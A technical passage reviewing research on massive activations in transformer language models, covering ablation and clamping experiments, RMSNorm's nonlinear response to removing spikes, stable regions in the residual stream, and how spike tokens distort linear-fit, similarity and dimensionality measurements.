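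Training can also reduce this dependence. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B while randomly dropping the weights of the five neurons, often at first and less often as training went on. For comparison, they used ordinary fine-tuning with a method that trains a small set of added weights. When they then removed the top three neurons, the ordinarily tuned model scored 40.3% on the multiple-choice tests, while the model trained with dropping scored 72.7%, close to its intact score of 76.4%. The training with dropping took only 579 steps. Further training also made up for the missing channels in BERT.

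Removing even a single weight can ruin a model. Yu and colleagues (2024) identified individual entries of $W_{\text{down}}$ that have this effect and called them super weights. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed those weights in five models. Zeroing two weights raised the WikiText perplexity of OLMo-1B from 13.09 to 47,951. Perplexity became infinite after zeroing one weight in Mistral-7B and three in Llama 3 8B.

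These weights probably connect a neuron that responds strongly to the first token with a channel that holds a massive activation, so deleting one would remove much of the spike in that channel. The set of identified weights seems stable across texts, at least in OLMo-1B, where the same nine weights were among those producing the largest activation spikes in all 1,000 texts that Subramanian and colleagues tried.

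The measured damage also depends on the metric. Removing two weights raised OLMo-7B's perplexity more than 4,000-fold, but its accuracy on easy science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Those questions only require the model to pick the likeliest of four fixed answers, which it can often still do when it can no longer predict ordinary text.

Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two of the largest weights in five other models, found no measurable effect, and concluded that the super-weight phenomenon is not universal. This evidence is weak because they chose the weights by size alone, without looking for activation spikes. They may have missed the weights that matter, since one of the five models is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a close relative of the Llama 3 model that broke without three of its weights. The result does show that a weight's size doesn't reliably indicate its importance. The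 largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B are larger than those in OLMo-1B, but removing them had no measurable effect.

### Clamping channels at every layer

The experiments by Sun, Chen and colleagues and by Owen and colleagues changed the values once. Li instead clamped the three spike channels, holding each at a fixed value at every layer boundary and for every token. This value was either zero or the channel's median in that layer. The channels in GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B are those named earlier, and in Pythia-410m they are 130, 357 and 966. As a control, Li clamped three random channels.

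| Measurement | GPT-2 | Pythia-410m | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, intact | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Cross-entropy, spike channels clamped | 8.3 | 9.2 | 14.1 |
| Attention to the first token, intact | 0.547 | 0.640 | 0.675 |
| Attention to the first token, clamped | 0.550 | 0.713 | 0.049 |

Li lists the cross-entropies without naming the models, so they are matched to models in the table by the order used elsewhere in the paper. Changing the random channels raised cross-entropy by at most 0.18, compared with 4.5 to 10.9 for the spike channels. Llama 3 8B ended up worse than uniform guessing, which would give about 11.8 for its vocabulary of roughly 128,000 tokens. The other two models stayed somewhat better than that.

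In Llama 3 8B, the clamp almost completely removes the attention sink but hardly changes the average attention from a token to itself or to the previous token. The attention that used to go to the first token spreads out over the text. A typical token's attention is then as spread out as if it were divided equally among about 47 tokens, up from about 4.

GPT-2 and Pythia-410m keep their attention sinks when the values are changed, but they still lose most of their ability to predict text. Losing the sink therefore can't explain the damage in these two models, and it may not explain all of it in Llama. Losing the damping that sinks provide can't explain the damage in GPT-2 and Pythia-410m either, because Li's measure of how strongly attention can amplify differences between tokens rose only from 1.94 to 2.40 in GPT-2 and fell from 1.63 to 1.14 in Pythia-410m. In Llama 3 8B, it rose from 1.41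 to 7.44.

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) reports that deleting channels had a small effect on the sink in Pythia-410m at training step 16,000 of 143,000. Deleting the three largest channels together lowered attention to the sink by 0.08, while deleting just one lowered it by at most 0.015. The channels can evidently partly replace each other.

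Zeroing GPT-2's massive activations once, as Owen and colleagues did, is nearly harmless, but the clamp damages the model. The clamp acts at every layer and on every token, and either difference could explain the damage. Later layers may rebuild the spike after a single edit, but the clamp prevents them from doing so. The clamp also erases whatever ordinary tokens store in these channels, and GPT-2 may well use the channels for more than the spike. Clamping only the first token at every layer would separate these explanations.

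Results for Llama 3 8B also suggest that the clamp does more than remove the spike. The clamp raised cross-entropy by 10.9, while Oh and colleagues raised it by about 2.9 when they deleted the five neurons that produce most of the spike. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different texts and the remaining neurons may still produce a smaller spike. The 2.9 increase is also hard to reconcile with the infinite perplexity that Subramanian and colleagues got from deleting three weights in the same model.

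Li acknowledges that clamping whole channels is a stronger edit than changing single values. Li clamped only the top three channels and used only eight sequences. Differences of 4.5 or more are too large to be explained by the small sample, but the exact figures could change with more text. Li doesn't specify whether the reported losses come from clamping to zero or to the median.

### What the controls match

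Nearly all these experiments compare changing the spikes with changing an equal number of ordinary values, channels or weights. This control shows that the spikes are unusual, but not whether the model needs those particular values or would break after any change of that size.

The two massive activations at the first token of LLaMA2-7B give that token's vector a squared length of about 8.8 million, so zeroing them moves the vector by about 2,970. Zeroing two values of 0.2 moves it by about 0.28, roughly 10,000 times less. Cross-entropy could rise by about 0.0009 without changing a perplexity of 5.47 rounded to two decimals. If damage grew in proportion to the size of the change, an edit 10,000 times larger could add about 9 to cross-entropy, more than the 7.5 that Owen and colleagues measured. There is no reason to expect exact proportionality, but the control can't rule it out.

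Mean ablation sets the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B to its mean. This often changes the activation by 100 or more, hundreds of times the change in the control, but perplexity on WikiText stays at 5.47. A large change to this value is therefore not harmful in itself, at least if most of the value remains.

Kovaleva and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison for whole channels. In BERT-base, they disabled the LayerNorm parameters with the largest scales or the largest biases, wherever they were in the model.

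| Parameters disabled in BERT-base | Loss with 24 parameters | Loss with 48 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Random | 2.31 | 2.32 |
| Largest scales | 2.72 | 2.74 |
| Largest biases | 3.21 | 3.42 |
| Outlier dimensions | 3.32 (308) or 2.44 (381) | 4.53 (both) |

Removing the 24 largest biases does almost as much damage as removing channel 308 and much more than removing channel 381. Removing the 48 largest does about half as much damage as removing both channels. Kovaleva and colleagues conclude that the size of the parameters and their consistent position across layers both matter. But they picked channels 308 and 381 for their large scales and biases, so many of the largest biases probably belong to these channels. If so, the control removes many of the same parameters as the experiment and is weak evidence about large parameters in other channels.

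Studies of other questions have used better controls. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tests what happens when whole blocks are removed from a vision model. Its controls include a change of the same length, at the same tokens and the same point in the network, but unrelated to what the block computed. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a residual stream vector into many learned features. The paper compares removing a chosen set of features with removing random features that together contribute a vector of about the same length.

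A literature search found no experiment that measures a language model's loss after deleting massive activations and uses a size-matched control. The only size-matched controls it found for massive activations come from McClendon and colleagues, who studied training instead. They changed channels in a model with 51 million parameters, resumed training and measured how far the values moved back. At first, training seemed to affect the massive activation differently from a random channel.

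The difference disappeared when the changes were matched in size, by enlarging either the massive activation alone or the 16 largest channels together so that the token's root mean square rose by the same amount. Training removed 73% of the excess for the massive activation and 71% for the 16 channels, compared with about 20% for a small random channel. The effect is therefore a property of large channels in general, not specifically of the massive activation.

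This result may not apply to damage in larger models. In the small model, many channels have values of similar size, and deleting the massive activation changes the token's root mean square by only about 5%. In LLaMA2-7B, deleting the massive activation would cut the root mean square from about 46 to less than 1. Fully trained models also don't have many channels with values of similar size. In Pythia-410m, three channels hold 99% of the sink token's squared length by the end of training, up from 55% at step 16,000.

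In such models, zeroing ordinary values can't serve as a size-matched control, because there aren't enough of them. An ordinary token in LLaMA2-7B has a squared length of roughly 1,000, so matching the spike would require zeroing more than 8,000 whole tokens, twice as many as fit in the model's context.

The control would have to add or move values instead of zeroing them. For example, it could move the two massive activations to two other channels of the same token. This changes the vector even more than zeroing does, but preserves its length and leaves the ordinary channels just as small after normalization. If the model still worked, that would mean it needs only a very long vector at that token. If it broke, that would mean it needs the values in those particular channels, which we would expect if its key and value matrices have adapted to them.

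## Why a small change does little and removal does much

Setting LLaMA2-7B's massive activations to their mean values often changes the largest one by 100 or more and does no measurable harm, but setting them to zero breaks the model. Each block receives these values only after RMSNorm has normalized them. RMSNorm's output hardly changes when a massive activation shrinks by half or even by 90%, but it changes completely as the last few percent are removed.

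### The derivative of RMSNorm

Let $x$ be the residual stream vector at one token, $r$ its root mean square and $y$ the normalized vector, so that $y_i = g_i x_i / r$. A change to channel $j$ always changes the shared denominator $r$, and it also changes the numerator of $y_j$. Since $r^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k^2$, the derivative of $r$ with respect to $x_j$ is $x_j/(d\,r)$. The quotient rule then gives

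$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j} = g_i\left(\frac{\delta_{ij}}{r} - \frac{x_i x_j}{d\,r^3}\right)$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. With the learned scales on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, the whole Jacobian is

$$J = \frac{1}{r}D - \frac{1}{r^3 d}\,D\,x x^\top$$

The term $\frac{1}{r}D$ divides every change by $r$. If $r$ is 40 at a spike token and 0.4 at an ordinary token, the same change to an ordinary channel affects the next block's input a hundredth as much at the spike token as at the ordinary token.

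The other term depends on the direction of $x$. Because $\lVert x\rVert^2 = d\,r^2$, the Jacobian can also take the form

$$J = \frac{1}{r}\,D\left(I - \frac{x x^\top}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\right)$$

*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) gives this version without the learned scales. The matrix in parentheses is a projection that removes the part of a change along $x$ and keeps the perpendicular part, because stretching $x$ without turning it leaves $y$ the same. The vector of a spike token points almost exactly along its massive activations, so a small change to their size is nearly a pure stretch. LayerNorm's Jacobian has the same structure after the mean is subtracted.

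The residual connection carries the change to the spike forward at full size, and each later normalization suppresses it again.

*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) proves that RMSNorm can multiply the length of a small change by at most the largest learned scale divided by $r$. The same limit applies to gradients, the derivatives of the loss, because they pass backwards through the transpose of $J$. In two models, with 0.1 billion and 1 billion parameters, normalization shrank gradients more at tokens with longer vectors. Almost all of the longest vectors were at the first token.

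McClendon and colleagues tested the dependence on $r$ by ablating large channels one at a time in their 51-million-parameter model. They multiplied the length of the gradient at the sink token by the token's root mean square. The product stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, and was 0.94 when they ablated the massive activation. The token's overall size therefore predicts the shrinkage well, regardless of which channel makes the token large.

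The whole model can still be sensitive to the first token even when one normalization step responds little to a change there. Many later tokens attend to the first token, so their gradients add up there. In the models that Chen and colleagues examined, the gradient at the normalized input to attention was typically 10 to 100 times larger at the first token than the average over the next 31 tokens. This ratio may overstate the difference on a single text, because they summed gradients over a whole batch before measuring the length of the sum, which favours a token whose gradients point the same way in every text. The division by $r$ then offsets much of this concentration, and Chen and colleagues propose this offset as a reason why training produces spikes.

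### A calculation with one spike

Suppose that a token has one massive activation $a$, that its other channels have a combined length $s$, and that all the learned scales are 1. The normalized spike and its slope are

$$y = \frac{\sqrt{d}\,a}{\sqrt{a^2+s^2}}, \qquad \frac{dy}{da} = \frac{\sqrt{d}\,s^2}{(a^2+s^2)^{3/2}}$$

LLaMA2-7B has $d = 4{,}096$ channels, and its largest activation averages about 2,557. If we assume every other channel has a magnitude of 0.4, then $s = 25.6$ and $r$ is about 40. The normalized spike is 63.997, just below its ceiling of 64, and its slope is about 0.0000025. Dividing by $r$ alone would give a slope of 0.025, so the projection reduces the slope by another factor of 10,000.

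From this slope, a linear estimate predicts that setting $a$ to zero will lower the normalized spike by 0.006. It actually falls by 64. The ratio of the true drop to the predicted drop is

$$\frac{y}{a\,(dy/da)} = \frac{a^2+s^2}{s^2} \approx 10{,}000$$

The table shows what happens at intermediate sizes.

| Spike kept | Normalized spike | Linear estimate | Each other channel | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
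| 100% | 63.997 | 63.997 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 50% | 63.987 | 63.994 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| 10% | 63.7 | 63.991 | 0.10 | 0.019 |
| 3% | 60.7 | 63.991 | 0.32 | 0.020 |
| 1% | 45.2 | 63.990 | 0.71 | 0.020 |
| 0% | 0 | 63.990 | 1.00 | 0.020 |

The spike's normalized value drops to 45 only after the spike has lost 99% of its size, then falls to zero as the last 1% is removed. Removing the spike also makes the normalized values of all other channels about 100 times larger, because the spike no longer inflates the denominator. The linear estimate predicts that these values will only double.

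The factor of 10,000 applies to the spike's own channel. For the whole normalized vector, the linear estimate predicts a shift of length 0.64, while the true shift is about 90, so the estimate is too small by a factor of about 140. The true shift is this large because removing the spike turns the vector by almost a right angle while leaving its length at 64.

These figures depend on the assumed value of $s$. The factor for the spike channel would be 40,000 if the other channels had magnitude 0.2, and 1,600 if they had magnitude 1. The factor could be even lower in the real model. In one recorded hidden state of LLaMA2-7B, the fifth-largest value is 156.9, and the zeroing experiment would leave it in place. If that value belongs to the first token, $s$ is at least 157 and the factor is at most about 270. Even then, the linear estimate would be useless for predicting the effect of removal.

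The size of the error depends only on the removed values' share of the token's squared length. If that share is $f$, the factor is $1/(1-f)$. McClendon and colleagues report figures that let us compare models, but they used LayerNorm models, for which the formula is approximate.

| Values removed together | Share of squared length | Error factor |
|---|---|---|
| Largest channel, 51M model | about 10% | 1.1 |
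| Top three channels, Pythia-410m at step 16,000 | 55% | 2.2 |
| Top three channels, Pythia-410m at the end of training | 99% | 100 |
| One spike in the calculation above | 99.99% | 10,000 |

In the smallest model, a linear estimate of the normalized value would be wrong by only about a tenth. The error becomes severe only when a few channels dominate the vector, as they do in Pythia-410m by the end of training.

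These effects are calculated for one normalization step, not measured in a whole model. The attention and feed-forward weights that follow determine whether a change in the normalized vector affects the prediction.

### Several spikes at one token

The first token of LLaMA2-7B also has a second massive activation, averaging −1,507. Removing only the larger one would leave the denominator high because the smaller one would remain, so the ordinary channels would only double in size. The normalized value of the larger spike would fall from 55 to 0, about 4 times the linear estimate of 14 from its slope. The one-spike calculation therefore applies when both values shrink or disappear together, as in the ablation experiments.

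Pythia-410m shows a similar dependence between channels. At training step 16,000, ablating the top three channels together reduced attention to the sink by about three times the sum of the reductions from ablating each one alone. Normalization can explain part of this. If each of the three supplied an equal share of the 55%, removing one would enlarge the ordinary channels by 11%, while removing all three would enlarge them by 49%. This joint effect is only about one and a half times the sum of the separate effects, so the rest must come from elsewhere, probably the softmax in attention.

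### The learned scales

Removing a spike deletes a large input and enlarges all the small ones. The learned scales in $D$ partly determine which effect does more damage. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found that some models have very small scales on channels that are large at most tokens. One such scale is 0.006, compared with an average of 1. At that scale, a normalized value of 64 would contribute only 0.38 to the next block's input.

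In such a model, the large channel matters mainly through the denominator. Given the numbers from the one-spike calculation, the block's input would have a length of about 0.75 with the spike and 64 without it. Qiu and colleagues call this effect outlier-driven rescaling. Their experiments mostly concern channels that are large across many tokens.

Other models suppress their spike channels much less. In the 51M model, the scale on the massive activation was 0.69, compared with a median of about 1.25 for the other channels. In LLaMA2-7B, the spike channels produce the keys that Sun, Canziani and colleagues identify as the source of the attention sink, so removing the spikes probably harms the model in both ways.

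### Tests in trained models

The calculation agrees with Owen and colleagues' finding that mean ablation is nearly harmless. Lowering $a$ by 141, its standard deviation across texts, changes the normalized spike by 0.0004 and enlarges the other channels by 6%, from 0.0100 to 0.0106.

Somewhere between mean ablation and zeroing, the damage must grow faster than the square of the change to the activation, rather than simply in proportion to it. Zeroing changes the largest activation by 2,557, about 18 times the standard deviation, which is the typical change under mean ablation. We compare against the square because positive and negative deviations could cancel out in the average loss. On WikiText, mean ablation could raise cross-entropy by at most 0.002 without the rise showing after rounding. Multiplying this by $18^2$ gives about 0.6, far below the rise of 7.5 that Owen and colleagues measured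 after zeroing.

The most direct test would be to multiply the massive activations by 0.5, 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01 and record the loss each time. The one-spike calculation predicts that the loss would rise little at 0.5 and steeply somewhere below 0.1. A literature search found no such experiment, but it did find several similar ones.

#### Changing the spike through its cause

*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* varied the input channel that triggers the spike in Llama 3.2 1B. Attention to the first token stayed flat over a wide range of settings, then dropped abruptly. The results varied little across the ten sentences, with a standard deviation below 0.03.

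At the upper end of the sweep, raising the channel from its usual 8.81 to 25 did not change attention, even though the spike should become about eight times larger if it grows with the square of the channel's value. This is expected if the spike's normalized value is already near its ceiling.

The calculation also helps explain why the sink survived when the channel was set to zero. The remaining spike was about 50, by an earlier rough estimate, or an eighth of its usual size. This model has 2,048 channels. If the other channels had magnitudes of 0.4, a spike of 50 would still reach 94% of the maximum normalized value, so the next attention block would receive almost the same input as before.

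However, the sweep measured attention in one layer, not the loss. Attention weights come from a softmax, which flattens out when one token already receives nearly all the weight, so the flat part of the curve may come from the softmax as well as from normalization.

#### Scaling one channel in GPT-2

*the curious case of the bos token*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a more direct experiment that scaled the massive activation in channel 447 of GPT-2 and measured how much attention the first token received. Increasing the activation raised this attention in 99.9% of cases across all heads and positions from layer 4 to layer 11. Decreasing it had the opposite effect.

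This result counts how often attention rose, however small the increase, so it is compatible with the calculation, which predicts almost no response to a larger spike. Scaling channel 447 without scaling GPT-2's other two spike channels also turns the vector towards channel 447, which has a larger effect than scaling all three together.

#### Small changes to important weights

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024) showed that removing one super weight, a type of weight that causes the spikes, can ruin Llama-7B. In a separate test, Subramanian and colleagues changed the top five candidate super weights in each layer by only 0.0001. Using 50 inputs, they compared the effect on the loss with that of changing random weights by the same amount.

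The median ratio was 1.09, so in half the cases a tiny change to a candidate mattered at most 9% more than a tiny change to a random weight. The mean ratio was 3.39 and the maximum was 72. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that super weights are 3 to 72 times more sensitive, but that range runs from the mean to the maximum and doesn't describe a typical case. Some very large ratios may also arise because the random weight had almost no effect.

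The low median is only weak evidence that normalization hides small changes to a spike, because the five candidates from each layer probably include many weights that could even be removed without harm.

#### Limiting the values during training

Qiu and colleagues limited the size of residual stream values while training a model with 2 billion parameters. Without a limit, values reached about 6,000 and the final loss was 1.964. With a limit of 1,000, the loss curve had frequent spikes, but the final loss was only 0.006 higher. With a limit of 100 or less, training failed.

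The higher limit did little harm, which fits the flat part of the curve. The failure at 100 is harder to explain, because a spike of 100 among channels of 0.4 would still have 97% of its maximum normalized value. However, the other channels would be almost 60 times larger after normalization than with a spike of 6,000. If the model works only when those channels are small, the limit could do harm long before the normalized spike shrinks much. A model trained under a limit can also adapt to it, so this experiment doesn't show how a finished model would respond.

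#### Editing after normalization

A change made after normalization doesn't change the denominator, so it can't enlarge the other channels. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* masks entries of the input to attention that have large RMSNorm scales. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, this weakened the attention sinks and raised the average score on five tests slightly, from 64.43 to 64.91, without further training.

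The experiment doesn't show whether deleting the massive activations at this point is also harmless, because it masked entries according to their scales. If Qwen3-4B has small scales on its spike channels, as in the examples from Qiu and colleagues, the mask may have missed those channels. Zeroing the spike channels after normalization in LLaMA2-7B would separate the effect of losing the spike from the effect of enlarging everything else.

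### Stable regions at ordinary tokens

Ordinary tokens can also tolerate small changes and react sharply to larger ones, even though they have no massive activations. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took two texts and recorded the residual stream vectors $A$ and $B$ at their last tokens, after the first layer. They then ran the model on the first text with its vector replaced by

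$$A + \alpha\,(B - A)$$

for 50 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For each value, they measured how far the output of the last layer had moved from its original position.

One pair of texts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" as its last word. As $\alpha$ increased, the output of Qwen2-0.5B barely moved at first, then jumped, then barely moved again. For more similar texts, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the output moved almost in proportion to $\alpha$. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the residual stream contains stable regions, where the output changes little, separated by sharp boundaries.

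A repeat of the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated texts showed sharper jumps in larger models and later in training. In models with random weights, the curves were close to straight lines. Similar patterns appeared in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

Normalization alone can't explain these jumps. If $A$ and $B$ are perpendicular and equally long, the normalized vector turns only twice as fast at the midpoint as at the ends, which is too gradual for a sharp boundary. The untrained models also had normalization, but no clear regions. The flatness must therefore come from what several layers learn to do together. At a spike token, one division is enough to produce the flatness, and the derivation assumes no training beyond whatever made the spike large.

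Small changes still have some effect within a stable region. Jaca and colleagues added small random changes to token vectors in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and followed them through the layers. In the middle layers, the size of the effect was almost exactly proportional to the size of the initial change (it grew as the change to the power 0.993 ± 0.007). Rounding errors hid the effect of the smallest changes. A linear approximation can therefore work well for small changes at ordinary tokens, but it can't be used to tell whether a larger change would cross a boundary.

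### Sensitivity in different directions

In the experiments on stable regions, the vector's length could change along with its direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, kept the length fixed. They turned a vector $x$ by an angle $\theta$ towards a perpendicular direction $u$ of length 1:

$$x(\theta) = \cos\theta\; x + \sin\theta\,\lVert x\rVert\,u$$

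The change leaves RMSNorm's denominator the same, so any flat region must have another cause. The change was made at layer 2 and the response measured at the second-to-last layer, because earlier work had found flatter regions when more layers separated the two.

The outputs again stayed nearly constant for small angles. On one measure, they were up to about 70 times more sensitive in some directions than in others. To test whether meaningful directions are special, the team built 33 directions from pairs of texts that differed in one respect, such as gender, wealth or language. They compared turning towards one direction with turning towards a mixture of two.

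Their model of the response is

$$R(v) = F\left(\sum_i w_i\,\lvert f_i \cdot v\rvert^p\right)$$

where $v$ is the change to the vector, the $f_i$ are the directions, the $w_i$ are their weights and $F$ is some function. If $p = 2$, pure directions have no advantage over mixtures once each direction's own sensitivity is taken into account. If $p$ is greater than 2, a mixture needs a larger change to produce the same response.

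| Type of direction | Median $p$ in Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|
| Contrasts between texts | 2.30 |
| Directions from a sparse autoencoder | 2.19 |
| Directions found by maximizing the later response | 2.16 |
| Differences between random activations | 2.02 |
| Random directions | 2.02 |
| Directions of greatest variance | 1.97 |

The result for contrasts held in five other models, and $p$ fell towards 2 as the team rotated the directions away from the original contrasts. But pure directions have only a small advantage. If two directions are equally sensitive and $p = 2.3$, an even mixture needs a change about 5% larger to produce the same response.

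Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret this as a sign that later layers correct small errors while preserving meaningful signals. They acknowledge that the flat regions could instead come from a more general learned robustness. Their clear results in Gemma 2 9B seem to conflict with the exception that Janiak and colleagues reported for Gemma, though the two studies changed and measured the activations differently.

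Angles also provide a way to compare these experiments with changes to a spike. In Gemma 2 9B, turning an ordinary token's vector by 20° or 30° towards a concept changed what the model wrote about. In the one-spike calculation, halving the spike turns the normalized vector by only 0.6°, removing 90% of the spike turns it by 5°, removing 99% by 45°, and removing all of it by 89°.

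## What the spikes do to linear maps fitted to activations

RMSNorm removes most of a spike token's extra length from the next block's input, but a linear map fitted to the residual stream uses the vectors before normalization. There, the first token of LLaMA2-7B can be more than 100 times as long as its neighbours. In a least-squares fit, a token's weight grows with the square of its length, so the first token can count for as much as 13,000 ordinary ones.

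### Fitting and scoring a map

Let $X$ hold the vectors of $n$ tokens at one layer, one per row, and let $Y$ hold the vectors of the same tokens at the next layer. Centring subtracts each matrix's average row from all its rows, so the fitted map needs no constant vector $b$. Least squares then finds the matrix $A$ that minimizes the total squared error $\lVert XA - Y\rVert_F^2$, where the Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The usual score is the explained variance, $1 - \lVert XA-Y\rVert_F^2 / \lVert Y\rVert_F^2$. A perfect map scores 1, and predicting the average vector for every token scores 0. An orthogonal Procrustes fit minimizes the same error but allows only rotations and reflections.

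Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, generalized the Procrustes score to arbitrary matrices. They divide the centred $X$ and $Y$ by their Frobenius norms to get $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$, and define

$$\text{linearity score} = 1 - \min_A \lVert \tilde X A - \tilde Y\rVert_F^2$$

Dividing $X$ by a number only rescales $A$, and dividing $Y$ turns the squared error into a fraction of the total. The linearity score is therefore the fraction of the variance in $Y$ that the best linear map explains.

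The score also depends on how many tokens the fit uses. With fewer tokens than channels, an unrestricted map can usually fit every token exactly. With more tokens than channels, the expected score is still about $d/n$ when $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated random numbers, or 0.1 for 4,096 channels and 40,960 tokens. Scoring the map on new texts avoids this problem, but spike tokens can still distort the score.

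### A high score that ignores 99 tokens

Take a text of 100 tokens in the middle layers of LLaMA2-7B. The first token has a squared length of about 8.8 million. If the channels of the other 99 tokens have a typical magnitude of 0.4, each token has a squared length of about 655, which makes 64,845 in total. Now consider a map that gets the first token exactly right and outputs zero for all the others. Without centring, its explained variance is

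$$1 - \frac{64{,}845}{8{,}800{,}000 + 64{,}845} \approx 0.993$$

The map has no predictive value for 99% of the tokens. A 1% relative error on the first token would add 880 to the total error, more than getting an ordinary token completely wrong would add.

Centring the activations hardly helps. The average vector contains a hundredth of the spike, so subtracting it shifts every ordinary token by a vector of squared length 880, more than the token's own squared length of 655. A map that reproduces only the spike direction also reproduces this shift, so it still scores 0.993.

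Longer texts dilute a single spike, but only slowly:

| Tokens in the text, including one spike token | Score with the ordinary tokens ignored |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.993 |
| 1,000 | 0.931 |
| 4,096 | 0.766 |

Using more texts of the same length doesn't dilute the spikes at all, because each text brings its own first token.

### When the map itself is wrong

A map with a misleading score may still be good for ordinary tokens, though the score can't show whether it is. The activations of first tokens in different texts point in almost the same direction, so they determine what the map does along roughly one of its 4,096 input directions. An unrestricted fit can still use the ordinary tokens to determine what the map does along the rest.

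Restricted fits, such as ridge regression, are more vulnerable to the spikes. Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert A\rVert_F^2$ to keep the weights small. This multiplies the fitted response along each main direction of the data by $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the total squared length of the data along that direction. For 100 texts of 100 tokens, $\sigma^2$ is about 880 million along the spike and about 1,600 along each ordinary direction, if the ordinary tokens spread evenly. Setting $\lambda$ to 8,800, a hundred-thousandth of the spike's $\sigma^2$, leaves the response along the spike almost unchanged but shrinks the response along each ordinary direction to 15% of its proper size. Even if the layer copied its input, so that a perfect linear map existed, the fit would get ordinary tokens badly wrong and still score 0.995.

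Neither kind of fit can predict what happens when someone removes the spike. In the middle layers of LLaMA2-7B, the spike passes from layer to layer almost unchanged, so a fitted map copies it. Given an input without the spike, the map predicts an output without the spike and changes little else. In the real model, normalization then makes the token's ordinary channels about 100 times larger, and later tokens attend to it differently. The fitting data contain no first token without a spike. The map also treats each token separately, so it can't represent the effect on later tokens.

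### Similarity and dimensionality

Other measures based on products of activations have the same weakness. Timkey and van Schijndel computed cosine similarities for 500,000 random token pairs, then recomputed them without the channels that contributed most. The table shows how much of the variance in the original similarities the recomputed ones explained.

| Model and layer | One channel removed | Three channels removed |
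|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 11 | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 81.9% | 23.2% |
| Word2Vec (no transformer) | 99.8% | 99.3% |

In BERT and XLNet, a single channel out of 768 almost entirely determined which tokens looked alike. Euclidean distance led to similar conclusions.

Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed one channel at a time in one of the last four layers and measured how much the output probabilities changed. The channels that dominated similarity did not dominate the models' predictions in the same way, so a channel's share of a similarity score is a poor guide to its importance. This result is compatible with the severe damage in other ablation experiments, because many of those removed several channels together or edited much earlier layers.

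Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, measured effective dimensionality, the number of perpendicular directions needed to explain a given share of the variance. They found the directions with principal component analysis, which picks the direction of greatest variance first, then the next greatest, and so on. These are their results for the middle layer of six models:

| Model | Channels | Directions for 50% | For 70% | For 90% |
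|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 8 | 130 | 794 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 240 | 727 | 2,051 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4,096 | 310 | 896 | 2,279 |

Li and Subramani connect the low numbers to outlier dimensions. The largest activations they recorded were about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B.

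However, the Llama 3 models do have massive activations, and the sampling probably explains why they are missing here. Li and Subramani recorded vectors only at nouns, verbs and adjectives. Llama and Gemma tokenizers normally put a beginning-of-sequence marker before the text, and such a sample would never include it. GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 normally run without one, so a noun at the start of a sentence can be the first token and carry the spike. Of the six models, only OLMo 2 7B is known to lack massive activations. The differences in the table may therefore mostly reflect whether the samples included spike tokens, rather than whether the models compress their representations.

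Other directions can still carry information when the dimensionality is 1. Li and Subramani also trained linear classifiers on the same layers. In the middle layer of Pythia-6.9B, these classifiers identified a word's grammatical form, such as plural or past tense, with 97.4% accuracy and its dictionary form with 86.5% accuracy. For OLMo 2 7B, whose dimensionality is in the hundreds, the figures were 95.9% and 75.5%.

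### Published linearity scores

In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev and colleagues found linearity scores close to 1 at the layers of every decoder they tested, including GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM models. They centred the data and divided each matrix by its overall norm, but did not describe standardizing individual channels or excluding any tokens. The code's documentation indicates that the texts came from English Wikipedia, so the data probably included first tokens, although they don't confirm this or report how many tokens each fit used.

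For a model like LLaMA2-7B, such scores could come almost entirely from the spike. A typical middle block changes the massive activations by at most about 1%, so the identity matrix, which copies its input, predicts the spike token with a squared error of about 0.01%. In short texts, predicting that token this accurately is enough for a score near 0.99.

Razzhigaev and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is that each block adds little to the residual stream. This would also make ordinary tokens easy to predict, and both explanations can be true. To remove the residual connection's contribution, they repeated the measurement with $Y - X$, the change made by the layer, in place of $Y$, and the scores fell considerably.

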